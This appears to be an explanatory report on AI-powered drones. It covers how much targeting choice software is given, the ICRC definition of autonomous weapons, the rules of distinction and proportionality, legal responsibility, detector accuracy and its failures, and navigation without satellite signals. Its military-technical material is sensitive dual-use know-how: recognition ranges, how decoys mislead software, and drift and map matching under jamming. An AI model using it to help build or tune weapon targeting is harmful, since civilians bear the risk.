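# AI-powered drones: what they can recognise, navigate and decide, and who is legally responsible

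## What a drone can decide and what the law asks about it

AI-powered drones are unmanned aircraft in which machine-learning software does part of the work of a pilot or operator. The software may recognise objects in a camera image, work out the drone's position without satellite signals, steer around obstacles, follow a moving vehicle or choose which object to act on. Farmers, surveyors, rescue services and armed forces all fly such drones. When one causes harm, who is legally responsible depends a good deal on which choices a person made and which the software made.

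Suppose two drones in the same war each destroy a lorry and kill its civilian driver. A soldier flew the first drone over a video link, saw the lorry on a screen, mistook it for an army vehicle and struck it. Another soldier launched the second drone forty minutes before its strike, giving it an area marked on a map and a general description, "military lorries". Its onboard software found a lorry that matched the description, and nobody saw that lorry before the drone hit it.

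The same rules apply whether a civilian lorry is hit by a piloted drone or by one that picked its own target, and the damage is the same. For the piloted drone, a court can ask what the soldier saw, why the lorry looked military and whether there was time to check. It can't get answers to those questions for the drone that picked its own target, because no person was watching. Instead, it has to ask what the soldier knew at launch about traffic on that road, how often the software mistakes civilian lorries for military ones, and who set the size of the area and the length of the flight. It may also have to examine what was done by the people who trained, tested and bought the software.

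The two cases differ in what can be called machine discretion, the range of outcomes that human instructions leave open and onboard software decides. That range was close to zero for the piloted drone, but for the other it included which lorry, on which road, at what minute, and who was nearby.

### The working parts

A drone's sensors measure its surroundings and its own motion. They usually include a camera, sometimes a thermal camera, often a satellite-navigation receiver, and nearly always small instruments that measure acceleration and rotation. The autopilot is a small computer that keeps the drone stable and on course. Many times a second, it compares the drone's measured motion with the intended motion and adjusts the motors to correct any difference. Most autopilots run conventional code that programmers wrote rule by rule. A second, more powerful onboard computer handles heavier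 work such as image recognition. The radio link carries video to a person and commands back to the drone.

These parts work in a loop. Software uses the sensors' measurements to estimate where the aircraft is, how it is moving and what is nearby, such as a shape that is probably a lorry. A planning step compares this estimate with the drone's instructions and chooses the next move. The autopilot carries out the move, and the cycle repeats with new measurements. An accident can begin at any step. The software may misidentify the lorry, identify it correctly but plan badly, or plan well but fail to make the turn. Investigators need to know which step failed, since different companies may have supplied the software for each one.

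A drone's recognition software is usually a model trained on thousands of images that people have labelled. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers inside the model until its outputs match the labels. The model then uses those numbers to classify new images, and nobody can tell from reading the code how it will classify each one.

A person can take part in a drone's decisions wherever the radio link reaches. If jamming, hills or distance cut the link, software does the planning or the mission stops, which explains much of the military interest in onboard software. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, identifies two attractions of weapons that need no operator after launch: they work where communications fail, and they react faster. Whether a drone had a link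 can also be evidence of who or what chose its target. Partly because a Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 had no antenna, Ukrainian investigators concluded that it had picked its own target, according to *NYT* (2026). In that article, the independent Russian news outlet Meduza summarises New York Times reporting.

### Five degrees of machine discretion

In remote piloting, a person flies the drone over a radio link and makes every choice, while the autopilot keeps the aircraft steady. In assisted flight, software handles navigation and avoidance, and a person makes every choice about targets or tasks. For example, an engineer might tell a drone which bridge piers to photograph and let it find its own way around them.

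In lock-on, a person picks a particular object, such as a boat or a cyclist, and software keeps following it. In category search, a person sets an area and a kind of target, and software picks the particular object. A weapon that looks for radar transmitters within a set area works this way, and so would a crop sprayer that finds and treats thistles in a wheat field. In group search, several drones divide an area or a set of targets among themselves.

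| Degree | What a person chooses | What software settles | When the last human choice falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote piloting | Route, target or task, moment of action | Stability of the aircraft | At the moment of action, if the link holds |
| Assisted flight | Target or task, moment of action | Route, height, avoidance of obstacles | At the moment of action, if the link holds |
| Lock-on | The particular object | How to follow and reach that object | When the person picks the object, or later if the link still allows a cancellation |
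| Category search | Area, duration, kind of target | Which object, where and when | At launch or shortly after, before anyone knows which object; later only if a person can still intervene |
| Group search | Area, duration, kinds of target, number of drones | Which objects, where and when, and which drone takes which | When the person releases the group; later only if a person can still intervene |

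The largest step in the table is from lock-on to category search. An operator who uses lock-on has picked out a particular target and can be asked why, but one who uses category search has only described a kind of target. Meduza reported that, as of August 2026, armies in the war in Ukraine had used machine vision at scale only to lock onto targets that an operator had already chosen, though both sides were experimenting with drones that choose their own.

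The degree of autonomy describes part of a flight rather than a product. One drone may take off under remote piloting, cross a ridge in assisted flight and finish in lock-on once the signal fades. A court can therefore learn very little about a given strike from the word "autonomous" in a sales brochure, and much more from the flight log, if it survives.

The degrees also do not rank drones by danger. A category search for warships has few possible outcomes if it lasts ten minutes and covers a stretch of sea that merchant vessels avoid, but the same software could produce a great many if it searched a port for a day. A drone flown by a careless remote pilot can do more harm than either search.

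### What counts as an autonomous weapon system

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes and interprets the law of war, classes a weapon on this scale as autonomous if, once activated, it selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention (*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*). The definition is not legally binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that states meeting in Geneva in November 2026 failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

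The definition depends on two terms, activation and target profile. Activation is the last human act after which the system can select and engage targets without further input. It can happen after take-off, since a drone may fly to an area under remote piloting and become an autonomous weapon system only when the operator switches on the search. The target profile is the general description, such as a shape, a heat signature or a radar signal, that triggers a strike when sensors detect a match. The practical consequence that matters most in law, which the ICRC derives from these two features, is that the user does not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where.

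A drone using category search or group search meets the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon if it can apply force without a person's approval. The definition excludes drones that search an area, report what they find and wait for a person to approve each strike. It also excludes remote piloting, assisted flight and lock-on, because software that only navigates, or only locks onto a target a person has already defined, does not make a weapon autonomous. Computer tools that help people decide are outside the definition too, even when they rely on AI.

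The definition covers some very simple devices. A landmine that explodes under the weight of a vehicle selects and engages its target without human intervention once it has been laid, and its target profile is a certain pressure on a plate. The ICRC therefore treats mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. It also counts some loitering munitions, which are flying weapons that wait over an area for a target, and ship-mounted guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles. A weapon can thus be autonomous without using AI, and using an advanced AI model for navigation does not by itself make a weapon autonomous.

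Calling a weapon "autonomous" therefore does not determine whether it is lawful. Armed forces have used automatic ship defences for years, mostly against missiles and other plainly military objects, in places without civilians and with an operator who can intervene. The ICRC worries that these conditions are loosening as drones perform similar functions in more places and against more kinds of target.

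### The basic rules of attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, imposes duties on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, but not on machines. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the Geneva expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), records diplomats' provisional consensus on this point. Three IHL rules govern almost every drone strike.

Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting. Soldiers gain protection when they surrender, or when wounds or sickness leave them defenceless. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military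 advantage in the circumstances of the moment. A tank nearly always qualifies, but a civilian lorry that an army has borrowed qualifies only while it is carrying troops. The ICRC therefore considers a target profile for such lorries very risky, because fleeing civilians may be driving the same model. The rule also forbids indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a specific military objective.

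Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. Attackers may not proceed if they should expect the attack to cause harm to civilians or their property that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The test depends on what they should have expected when they made the decision, so severe civilian harm does not by itself prove a breach, and a reckless launch is not excused because it happened to cause little harm.

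Attackers put the other two rules into practice by taking precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Feasible means practically possible at the time, considering both humanitarian and military factors. In the ICRC's view, a commander who fails to take a precaution cannot blame the speed of an autonomous weapon if another available weapon would have left time for it.

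All three rules assume that someone makes a judgement, and with category search that judgement must be made early. Lawyers disagree about when an attack with such a weapon begins. The ICRC holds that it begins when the weapon is activated, because no human assessment has to follow. It concludes that the user must be satisfied in advance that every strike the system might carry out, anywhere in the area and at any time in the period, would be lawful. This is harder to establish for a busy road than for an empty stretch of sea.

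Boulanin and colleagues describe two ways to read IHL. It may regulate only effects, in which case an army may use any mix of people and machines as long as the effects it expects and causes are lawful. Or it may also require people to make the judgements its rules call for, in which case a drone with an excellent record could still be unlawful to use if no person made them. The ICRC takes the second view. Better software would do much to settle whether using a drone is lawful under the first reading, but much less under the second.

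### Three kinds of responsibility

Foreseeability and control matter in every branch of law on who is responsible for a drone, but their roles differ from branch to branch. Foreseeability is what a person knew, expected or should have expected about harm before it happened. Control is a person's power to set, limit, watch, change or stop what the system does.

A state is responsible when conduct attributable to it, such as that of its armed forces, breaches its international obligations, and it then owes reparation. For state responsibility, foreseeability matters mainly through the rules of attack, which depend on what the attackers should have expected. The state's control over an armed group outside its regular forces helps determine whether the group's acts count as the state's own.

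Criminal law deals with individuals and can send them to prison. Foreseeability helps show what the accused intended, knew or risked, and control helps show whether the accused caused the harm or, as a commander, could have prevented it.

Civil liability is the duty to compensate for damage, and it can fall on an operator, owner or manufacturer. Courts consider whether the harm was foreseeable when deciding if someone was careless and how much of the damage they must pay for. They also consider who had control when deciding whose job it was to prevent the harm. Some legal systems also impose strict liability, which applies regardless of fault, so a defendant may be liable just for operating the aircraft.

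Any of these claims requires tracing the damage back to people. Boulanin and colleagues treat the ability to do so as a condition of lawful use in war, alongside the ability to foresee and limit a weapon's effects, because nobody can assess or attribute a violation without such tracing. They also found it unsettled whether responsibility for using an autonomous weapon rests with one person or with several whose contributions add up. Claims about the same event can have different outcomes. For example, a court may acquit the soldier who launched the drone, for lack of intent, while the state that sent the soldier still owes reparation for the lorry and its driver.

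## Recognising objects from the air

An object detector is software that turns a camera image into a list of objects and their positions. In the case of the drone that picked its own target, a detector would have matched the civilian lorry to the description "military lorries". Much the same software helps a rescue drone look for a lost hiker. How reliable the results are depends on the software, the camera, the drone's height and what else is on the ground.

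### From image to list

The detector receives a digital image as a grid of numbers. A colour camera supplies three numbers for each pixel, for red, green and blue, and a thermal camera supplies one, for the strength of the infrared radiation. Many detectors first shrink the image to a standard size, such as 640 pixels across, because larger images take longer to process. This can remove fine detail before recognition begins.

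The model then computes features, which are numbers describing the patterns in each part of the image. In a convolutional network, the older of two common designs, small grids of weights slide across the image and produce a high number wherever a particular pattern occurs. Early layers detect edges and spots, and later layers combine these into larger patterns, such as a windscreen in front of a cargo bed. Transformers, the newer design, cut the image into square patches and compute how each relates to the others.

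In both designs the patterns come from training, so a model can depend on something no programmer would have chosen. In *Correctness Metric Matters*, Zhang and Su (2026) replaced only the background around a person's thermal image, and the detector's confidence changed.

The model uses these features to generate candidate boxes, often hundreds in one image. Each box has a class label from a fixed list and a confidence score between 0 and 1. If an object's class is not on the list, the software either misses the object or gives it the closest available label, so a combine harvester might be labelled a tank if the list includes tanks but no farm machinery.

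Finally, the software discards every candidate that scores below a threshold and, where several boxes cover one object, usually keeps only the highest-scoring one. With a threshold of 0.6, it keeps a truck at 0.83 and a car at 0.64 but discards a person at 0.41. Unless the developers log discarded candidates, neither the operator nor the drone's planning software receives any record of that person. Someone chooses the threshold, normally by testing different values on images kept out of training.

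Vision-language detectors don't need a fixed list of object categories. They learn from images paired with text, so a user can type a description and get boxes around whatever matches it. Most of their training images are taken at ground level and show a large object in the foreground. *DroneFINE* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that these models perform poorly on drone images until developers adapt them, and that they fail mostly on small, crowded objects. *OpenFlyV2* (2026) describes a small model built for aerial use that runs on the drone itself. It scored at least as well as Gemini 3 Flash, a much more general model, on five aerial vision tasks, and at least as well as GPT-5.5 on four of them. It got colours wrong in 19% of cases.

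### How developers measure accuracy

Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the software detects. If a set of images contains 100 lorries and the software reports 120, of which 90 are real, its precision is 75% and its recall is 90%. Raising the confidence threshold for reporting an object usually improves precision and lowers recall. A mountain rescue team might set a low threshold and accept many false alarms to avoid missing a casualty, but a threshold that low would be indefensible on a weapon.

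Testers judge a detection partly by how well its predicted box fits the true box. They divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover together, a measure called intersection over union. It is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. A detection commonly counts as correct if it scores at least 0.5 and has the right label.

Under this rule, a small position error matters more when the object is small. Zhang and Su give the example of a box 4 pixels wide and 12 high that is off by two pixels horizontally and one vertically. The overlap is only 0.30, so the detection counts as wrong even though the box lies on the person. The same error on a box of 32 by 96 pixels leaves an overlap of about 0.87. A poor score on tiny objects may therefore partly reflect imprecisely placed boxes rather than missed people.

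Average precision combines precision and recall for one class of object. To calculate it, a tester lowers the confidence threshold step by step, records the precision at each level of recall and averages the results. Mean average precision, or mAP, is the mean of those figures across all classes. Some developers report mAP at an overlap of 0.5. The stricter COCO version, which *MQCODet* (2026) uses for two of its test sets, averages mAP over ten overlaps from 0.50 to 0.95.

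An mAP of 48% summarises the detector's performance across every possible confidence threshold, so it does not mean that the detector is right 48% of the time. A drone in use runs at a single threshold. A court would therefore learn more from the precision and recall for lorries at the threshold used on the day, but few published tests include these figures.

### Why height matters

For a camera pointing straight down, the patch of ground that one pixel covers follows from a simple formula:

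Ground size of a pixel = height × pixel pitch ÷ focal length

Pixel pitch is the spacing of the light-sensitive elements on the camera chip. At a height of 300 metres, with a pitch of 3 micrometres and a lens with a focal length of 9 millimetres, each pixel covers 300 × 0.000003 ÷ 0.009 = 0.1 metres of ground. A car 4.5 metres long spans about 45 pixels, and a person seen from above, roughly half a metre across the shoulders, spans about 5. Doubling the height halves the number of pixels across each object, so the object's area contains a quarter as many.

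A longer lens restores the detail but covers less ground. With a 27-millimetre lens, the same person would span 15 pixels, and an image 4,000 pixels wide would cover about 133 metres instead of 400. The drone must then make more passes, or its operator must already know where to look.

Many of those pixels may never reach the detector if the frame is shrunk first. In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) filmed a person walking along a trail with a camera that recorded 3,840 pixels across. They ran the footage through YOLO11n, a small standard detector that they had trained on mountain search images. At 117 metres, with the whole frame shrunk to 640 pixels, the walker was among the sixteen strongest detections in 1.8% of frames. Cutting the frame into 24 tiles at full resolution raised this to 91.7%, but took 24 times the computation. At 9 metres, the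 figure was 3.8% with tiles and 69.2% with the shrunken frame, probably because a person at that height looks much larger than the people in the training images. The percentages come from short clips of one walker, dressed in red on bright gravel, and would not carry over to other scenes, but they show that a setting chosen for one height can fail at another.

Extra resolution also helps on larger collections of images, if the computer can handle it. In *LiG-DETR*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) doubled the width and height of the images going into a detector called RF-DETR. This raised its mAP from 29.4% to 37.4%, but its speed on a desktop graphics card fell from about 52 images a second to 12.

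Flying lower also has limits. *Alt-UAV* (Ryu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which buildings and trees block the view at low altitude, climbing clears them but makes the object look smaller, and flying directly overhead removes the side view that would help identify it. The paper's drone therefore searches from above the obstructions, then descends for a closer view before it accepts a match. A person reviewing a strike could ask whether the drone took that closer view, and from what angle.

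### Results on aerial test sets

Detectors designed for ordinary photographs used to do badly on aerial images. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey of the previous decade, cites one older detector that lost half its performance on drone images and another that lost 30%. Researchers have since built large collections of aerial images for training and testing. The best known, VisDrone, comes from 14 Chinese cities and has ten classes of people and vehicles. According to *DroneScan-YOLO* (2026), 68% of the labelled objects in VisDrone are smaller than 32 by 32 pixels.

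The strongest VisDrone result here comes from *Variable-Granularity Tokenization for High-Resolution Object Detection* (Islam, 2026), whose detector beat the previous best by six percentage points. Some other test sets add thermal images, which *HyperUAV* (2026) combines with colour images. In the table, "strict" marks the COCO version of mAP.

| Test images | Who supplied the figure | Measure | Result |
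|---|---|---|---|
| VisDrone, people and vehicles | Islam | Strict mAP | 48.4% |
| VisDrone, people and vehicles | Zhang and colleagues | Strict mAP | 37.1% |
| AI-TOD-v2, objects averaging 12.7 pixels | Islam | Strict mAP | 37.3% |
| DroneVehicle, colour and thermal | *HyperUAV* | Strict mAP | 69.0% |
| DroneVehicle, colour and thermal | *HyperUAV* | mAP at overlap 0.5 | 83.6% |
| HIT-UAV, people in thermal images | Zhang and Su | mAP | 93.6% |
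| HIT-UAV, with whole blocks of recordings kept out of training | Venkat and Anjali | Recall at 0.14 false alarms per image | 54.5% |

The two DroneVehicle rows describe the same detector, and their scores differ only because one required its boxes to fit more tightly. An overall score also hides large differences between classes. On VisDrone, the detector in *LiG-DETR* reached 64.4% for cars, 40.0% for trucks, 34.9% for pedestrians and 18.7% for three-wheelers with awnings. Its average of 37.1% is close to useless for judging how often software confuses trucks with something else.

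The best scores also tend to come from models that a small drone would struggle to run. Islam's model has 376 million parameters, about 145 times as many as YOLO11n. But Islam found a way to discard 60% of the image patches before the main computation and still score 44.6%, so the gap in computing needs may narrow.

The two HIT-UAV rows are not directly comparable, because they involve different detectors and one figure averages over all thresholds while the other fixes a low rate of false alarms. Venkat and Anjali also divided the images differently, keeping whole blocks of recordings out of training. Frames taken seconds apart on one flight are nearly identical, so if some go into training and others into the test, the detector is tested on scenes it has effectively been trained on. In a preliminary comparison using a much smaller detector of their own, recall was 32.7% on the published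 division of the images and 12.3% when they held out whole blocks. They caution that other differences between the two tests may account for part of the drop. They also found that 66 of the 103 test images in one release of HERIDAL, a set of mountain search images, were exact copies of training images.

Detectors have done worse in real searches than their test results suggested. Venkat and Anjali describe a 2023 study in which Thomas Manzini and Robin Murphy ran a detector on 18,759 frames from the search for a missing hiker, Patricia Wu-Murad. The detector had achieved 78.6% precision and 84.0% recall on the HERIDAL dataset, but in the search frames it produced no useful lead, missed members of the search team, and labelled bushes, rocks and branches as people.

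### Recognition ranges in Ukraine

Accounts of the war in Ukraine tend to describe drones' target recognition in terms of range. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, puts the earlier range at about 300 metres and that of newer software at 1 kilometre on average in combat and 2 kilometres in the best conditions. The study is based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, some of whom sell this software.

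*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) gives a less favourable account. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years said in May 2025 that the cameras on first-person-view drones, small craft that a pilot flies through a video feed, could not recognise targets at 500 metres. Both accounts could be accurate, because cheap drones often carry poor cameras and "recognise" may mean anything from noticing a vehicle to naming its type.

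The size of the object matters as much. With the camera from the earlier calculation, a seven-metre armoured vehicle 1 kilometre below would span about 21 pixels and a person's shoulders fewer than two. A longer lens would increase both figures, but the vehicle would remain far easier to recognise. Software that can recognise the vehicle from 1 kilometre may therefore miss a civilian standing beside it. The CSIS ranges also come without error rates.

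The Ukrainian defence ministry gives a figure closer to recall. According to its *Smart weapons*, the ministry's Avengers system detects 70% of the enemy equipment that appears in the army's shared video streams and takes 2.2 seconds per item. The ministry trains models on 5 million labelled battlefield frames. It gives no false alarm rate, so readers can't work out how often an alert is right.

### The same model on two roads

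The answer to that question also depends on how common the targets are, so even a full set of test results would not settle it. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 vehicles in each of two places. It has a recall of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, which here means that it wrongly flags 5% of the vehicles that are not targets.

| | Public road, 2% targets | Military column, 90% targets |
|---|---|---|
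| Targets present | 20 | 900 |
| Targets flagged | 18 | 810 |
| Other vehicles present | 980 | 100 |
| Other vehicles flagged by mistake | 49 | 5 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 18 of 67, or 27% | 810 of 815, or 99% |

The software is identical in both columns. On the public road, it wrongly flags 49 vehicles because there are so many ordinary vehicles there. Statisticians call the share of targets among all vehicles the base rate.

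If half the vehicles in a manufacturer's test images were targets, 95% of the alarms would be right, and the manufacturer could honestly quote that figure too. A buyer who expected 95% on the public road would be badly mistaken. For 90% of alarms to be right on that road, with recall unchanged, the detector could wrongly flag at most 2 of the 980 other vehicles. Its false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.2%, some 25 times lower than it is now.

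Detecting an object repeatedly does not necessarily make the identification more reliable. If a certain model of farm lorry resembles an army lorry, the software may mislabel it in every frame, so thirty matching detections of one vehicle are not thirty independent checks. Tracking an object over time is a separate function, and it can retain the original wrong label.

Rescue drones have the same difficulty, since nearly all the ground they search has nobody on it. In one of Venkat and Anjali's tests, a larger model on a ground computer re-scored the drone's sixteen best candidates, and 0.64 false detections per image remained. At two images a second, that is about 77 a minute. Many of them may be repeat detections of the same rock, so an operator would not necessarily get 77 separate alerts, but a person or a program would still have to sort them.

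The calculation with the two roads is optimistic in assuming that recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same, since they usually vary from place to place.

### Unfamiliar conditions

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it is used in. Zhang, Gao and colleagues measured its effect by training detectors only on VisDrone images taken in cloudy weather. Their own detector scored 34.8% on other cloudy images, 28.4% in sunshine, 26.7% in fog and 22.0% at night. The image sets may also differ in streets and traffic, so light and weather might not explain the whole drop.

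In one comparison, the detector YOLO26-L beat RF-DETR by 33.0% to 29.5% under cloud but lost by 13.5% to 19.5% at night. A buyer who tested them only by day would have picked the worse detector for night flights.

A detection threshold set at one location can also produce too many false alarms at another. Venkat and Anjali set thresholds for YOLO11n at one location to give a target number of false alarms per image, then kept them fixed. At new locations, the detector produced 1.7 to 3.4 times the target. Re-scoring the candidates on the ground raised recall by about nine percentage points but did not reliably reduce false alarms.

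Adding a thermal camera helps in the dark and sometimes in bad weather. The combined detector in *HyperUAV* scored 68.8% on a test set covering five weather conditions, and its lead over earlier methods was especially clear in fog. But according to CSIS, fog, rain, snow and night can sharply reduce what both ordinary and infrared sensors pick up, and dense cities confuse both software and trained operators.

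### Cover and decoys

Partial cover removes some of the pattern the model needs. Venkat and Anjali filmed a motionless person in ordinary earth-coloured clothing, lying in the open from a height of 117 metres, sitting by a tree from 90 and half under branches from 60. In the best arrangement they tried, YOLO11n had the person among its sixteen strongest detections in at most 7.5% of frames. When the person wore a bright vest, the rate rose to up to 100% at 90 metres and 95% at 60, but no detector exceeded 33% at 117 metres. Height, posture, clothing and cover all changed between clips, so the test cannot show which mattered most.

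Other equipment can do better under trees. In a 2021 experiment cited by Venkat and Anjali, David Schedl and colleagues combined thermal images from many positions along a flight path to suppress the leaves between the drone and the ground, and found 38 of 42 hidden people. The drone flew at about 35 metres and one metre a second. At that speed, the method is practical for searching a wood for a casualty but would take far too long over a whole district.

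In war, armies also try to mislead the software. Both sides in Ukraine use inflatable tanks, false artillery positions and camouflage, according to CSIS. In the same study, CSIS says that AI software counters decoys that would fool the human eye, yet lists decoys among the main obstacles to automatic recognition. The most likely explanation is that software learns to recognise the deceptions in its training images but remains vulnerable to new ones, which is why Ukrainian engineers keep retraining their models on recent footage.

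A drone can behave oddly without enemy interference. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle but turned aside at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. It is unclear from the video whether recognition, tracking or steering failed.

### What a confidence score means

A detection score of 0.9 represents a 90% chance of being right only if the detector is calibrated, so that nine in ten detections with that score are correct. Training does not guarantee calibration. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that neural networks are often more confident than they are accurate, and that they may become overconfident on a new kind of data.

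*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detectors in changed conditions, finds that confidence scores can be too low as well as too high, and that the mismatch can vary with the class and size of the object. Zhang and Su studied a training method meant to improve calibration, which taught the model to lower its confidence whenever a box overlapped the true one by less than half. For tiny people in thermal images, it made calibration worse. By their alternative measure, which does not penalise a small shift more heavily on a small box, 83.8% of the supposedly wrong detections they examined counted as correct, so the method had been training the detector to lower its confidence in good detections.

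Developers can recalibrate confidence scores on new labelled images, but this doesn't make the detector better at finding objects. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses an experiment with foggy road scenes in which recalibration improved the scores, but the detector still placed objects less accurately than in clear air. Scores that are well calibrated on test images where half the vehicles are targets will also be much too high on a road where 2% are. Objects that the software misses get no score, so the scores in a log can be well calibrated even if the detector missed half the people present.

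### What an image shows and what the law asks

Even a detector that found every truck without a single false alarm would report only that the trucks were there. A truck's status under the rule of distinction depends on its use at the time, and the same truck may carry shells in the morning and flour in the afternoon. An intelligence analyst would weigh evidence such as the truck's load, the vehicles around it, intercepted messages and its earlier movements. A detector working on one image has, at most, the evidence visible in that image.

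Recognition software can assign classes only by appearance, even when a class name sounds like a legal finding. ZIR System, a Ukrainian company in the CSIS study, makes software that recognises infantry, civilian automobiles, minivans, trucks, artillery, tanks and other military equipment. The software may label a car a "civilian automobile" even if soldiers are using it. A developer could add a "military truck" class, but whoever labelled the training images would have to decide which trucks belonged in it, perhaps from green paint or a canvas cover. The model would learn those signs and apply them to a farmer's army-surplus lorry too.

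The gap is wider for people. "Infantry" covers a soldier who is firing, one who is surrendering and one who is too badly wounded to fight, and the law protects the last two from attack. Developers could train software to look for raised hands or a white cloth, which may be visible at close range. But in the earlier example, a person 300 metres away spans about 5 pixels, which is hardly enough to show a gesture. Even a sharp picture of a man lying on the ground may not show whether he is wounded, asleep or taking aim. A civilian holding a rifle is not necessarily taking part in the fighting.

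Appearance is a better guide to objects that only armed forces use, so "tank" is a much safer class than "truck". But a burnt-out tank can have the same outline as a working one, and hitting it again may gain nothing. CSIS reports that the thermal camera on Skydio's X10D, an American reconnaissance drone, helps operators judge whether a vehicle ran recently or stands abandoned. A warm engine is good evidence that the vehicle works, but it does not identify the people inside.

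The rules on proportionality and precautions also require attackers to consider people who are not targets, so missing a person can be as serious as a false detection. In the clips of the still person in earth-coloured clothes, the software left that person out of its sixteen best candidates in more than nine frames out of ten. An attacker who assumed that nobody was beside a truck because the software drew no "person" box there would usually have been wrong.

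## Navigating and planning a flight without a pilot

A drone has to reach the right road before it can detect military lorries there. In assisted flight, software works out the drone's position, chooses a route and steers around obstacles.

Most drones get their position from satellite navigation, such as the American GPS. A receiver picks up radio signals from several satellites and calculates its position from their arrival times. The signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a jammer can drown them out, and tall buildings can block them. A spoofer sends imitation signals, which can do more damage than jamming because the receiver keeps producing a believable but wrong position.

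### Adding up the drone's own movements

Without satellite signals, a drone can start from a known point and add up its own movements, a method called odometry. Its inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation. Software adds up the acceleration to get speed and adds up the speed to get distance, so a small constant error in the measured acceleration grows with the square of the time:

Position error = ½ × acceleration error × time²

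An acceleration error of 0.05 m/s², about 0.5% of gravity, puts the position estimate off by 90 metres after one minute and 9 kilometres after ten.

A camera limits this growth. Software picks out distinctive points, such as the corner of a roof, and follows them from one image to the next. It works out how the camera moved and turned from the way many of these points shift together. A single camera can't determine scale, because a model village filmed from close up looks the same as a real one filmed from high above. The inertial sensors provide the scale. Engineers call the combination visual-inertial odometry.

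The position estimate still drifts, because the software adds each small movement, including its error, to a running total. If the error grows by 1% of the distance flown, the estimate is 200 metres out after 20 kilometres, a flight of about 22 minutes at 15 metres per second. A heading error of one degree would by itself put the drone about 350 metres to one side over the same distance.

### Matching the view to a map

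To remove the drift, the drone has to recognise the ground below it, so it carries stored images of the region, usually satellite photographs. The software adjusts the current camera image for height and tilt so that it resembles a view from straight above. It then searches the stored images around the estimated position for the place where roads, roofs and field edges line up best. If the match is good enough, the software uses it as a new measurement of the drone's position.

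A program called a filter then combines the new measurement with the old estimate, giving more weight to the less uncertain one. It usually weights each by one over the square of its uncertainty. If the odometry is uncertain by 100 metres and the match by 10, the match counts 100 times as much and the estimate moves nearly all the way to it. The next table assumes drift of 1% and a match every 5 kilometres that leaves an error of 10 metres.

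| Distance flown | Error with odometry alone | Error just before a match | Error just after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 50 m | 50 m | 10 m |
| 10 km | 100 m | 60 m | 10 m |
| 20 km | 200 m | 60 m | 10 m |

A false match can make a good position estimate wrong. On an estate of identical houses, the software might match the view to the next street, and the filter would then treat the wrong position as accurate. Developers guard against this by rejecting matches that are implausibly far from the expected position, but if the estimate has already drifted far, this check can reject a correct match.

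Matching fails where the ground doesn't look like the stored image. Snow hides road edges and field boundaries. At night an ordinary camera records little except lights, and a thermal image looks quite different from a daylight photograph. Water, desert and large fields have few shapes to match. Stored images also go out of date, especially quickly in a war that destroys buildings. The system in *Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments* (2026) compares the shapes of buildings with a map of their footprints. Footprints should change less with the seasons than colours do, but they don't help in open country or among ruins.

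*Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (2025) describes the system that won a German challenge for drones flying without satellite navigation. The system compares changes in height with a stored height map. In the field tests below, every flight was shorter than a kilometre, and the errors are root-mean-square averages, which give extra weight to large errors.

| Surroundings | Odometry alone | With map correction |
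|---|---|---|
| Forest and open field | 8 m | 5 m |
| Forest and open field, started from a deliberately wrong position | 36 m | 13 m |
| Town | 31 m | 10 m |
| Town and open field, first flight | 14 m | 11 m |
| Town and open field, second flight | 9 m | 11 m |

Over open fields the system relied mostly on odometry. On the last flight the correction seems to have made the position estimate slightly worse, but the team had only an approximate record of the true position, so a difference of 2 metres means little.

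A published accuracy figure may cover only part of a flight, so it helps to check which part. *Hierarchical Image Matching for UAV Absolute Visual Localization* (2025), which matches drone images to satellite images, reports average error and success rate only for the stretches where the position estimate had not drifted away, so these figures don't show how often the drone gets lost.

Armed forces already rely on the method. Ukraine's defence ministry said in June 2026 that some of its longer-range drones compare roads, rivers and the shape of the land with stored satellite images, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of Ukrainian drones that successfully engage a target from 10–20% to 70–80%. This increase is a poor measure of navigation accuracy because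 much of it comes from needing neither a radio link nor a skilled pilot. CSIS describes the precision as not very high and says Ukrainian forces expect a hit within a "reasonable radius".

### Choosing a path

Once a drone has located its position, it needs a route. Planning software commonly divides a map into squares and gives each one a penalty score that combines everything the developers want the drone to avoid, such as distance, danger or noise. It then searches for the route with the lowest total score.

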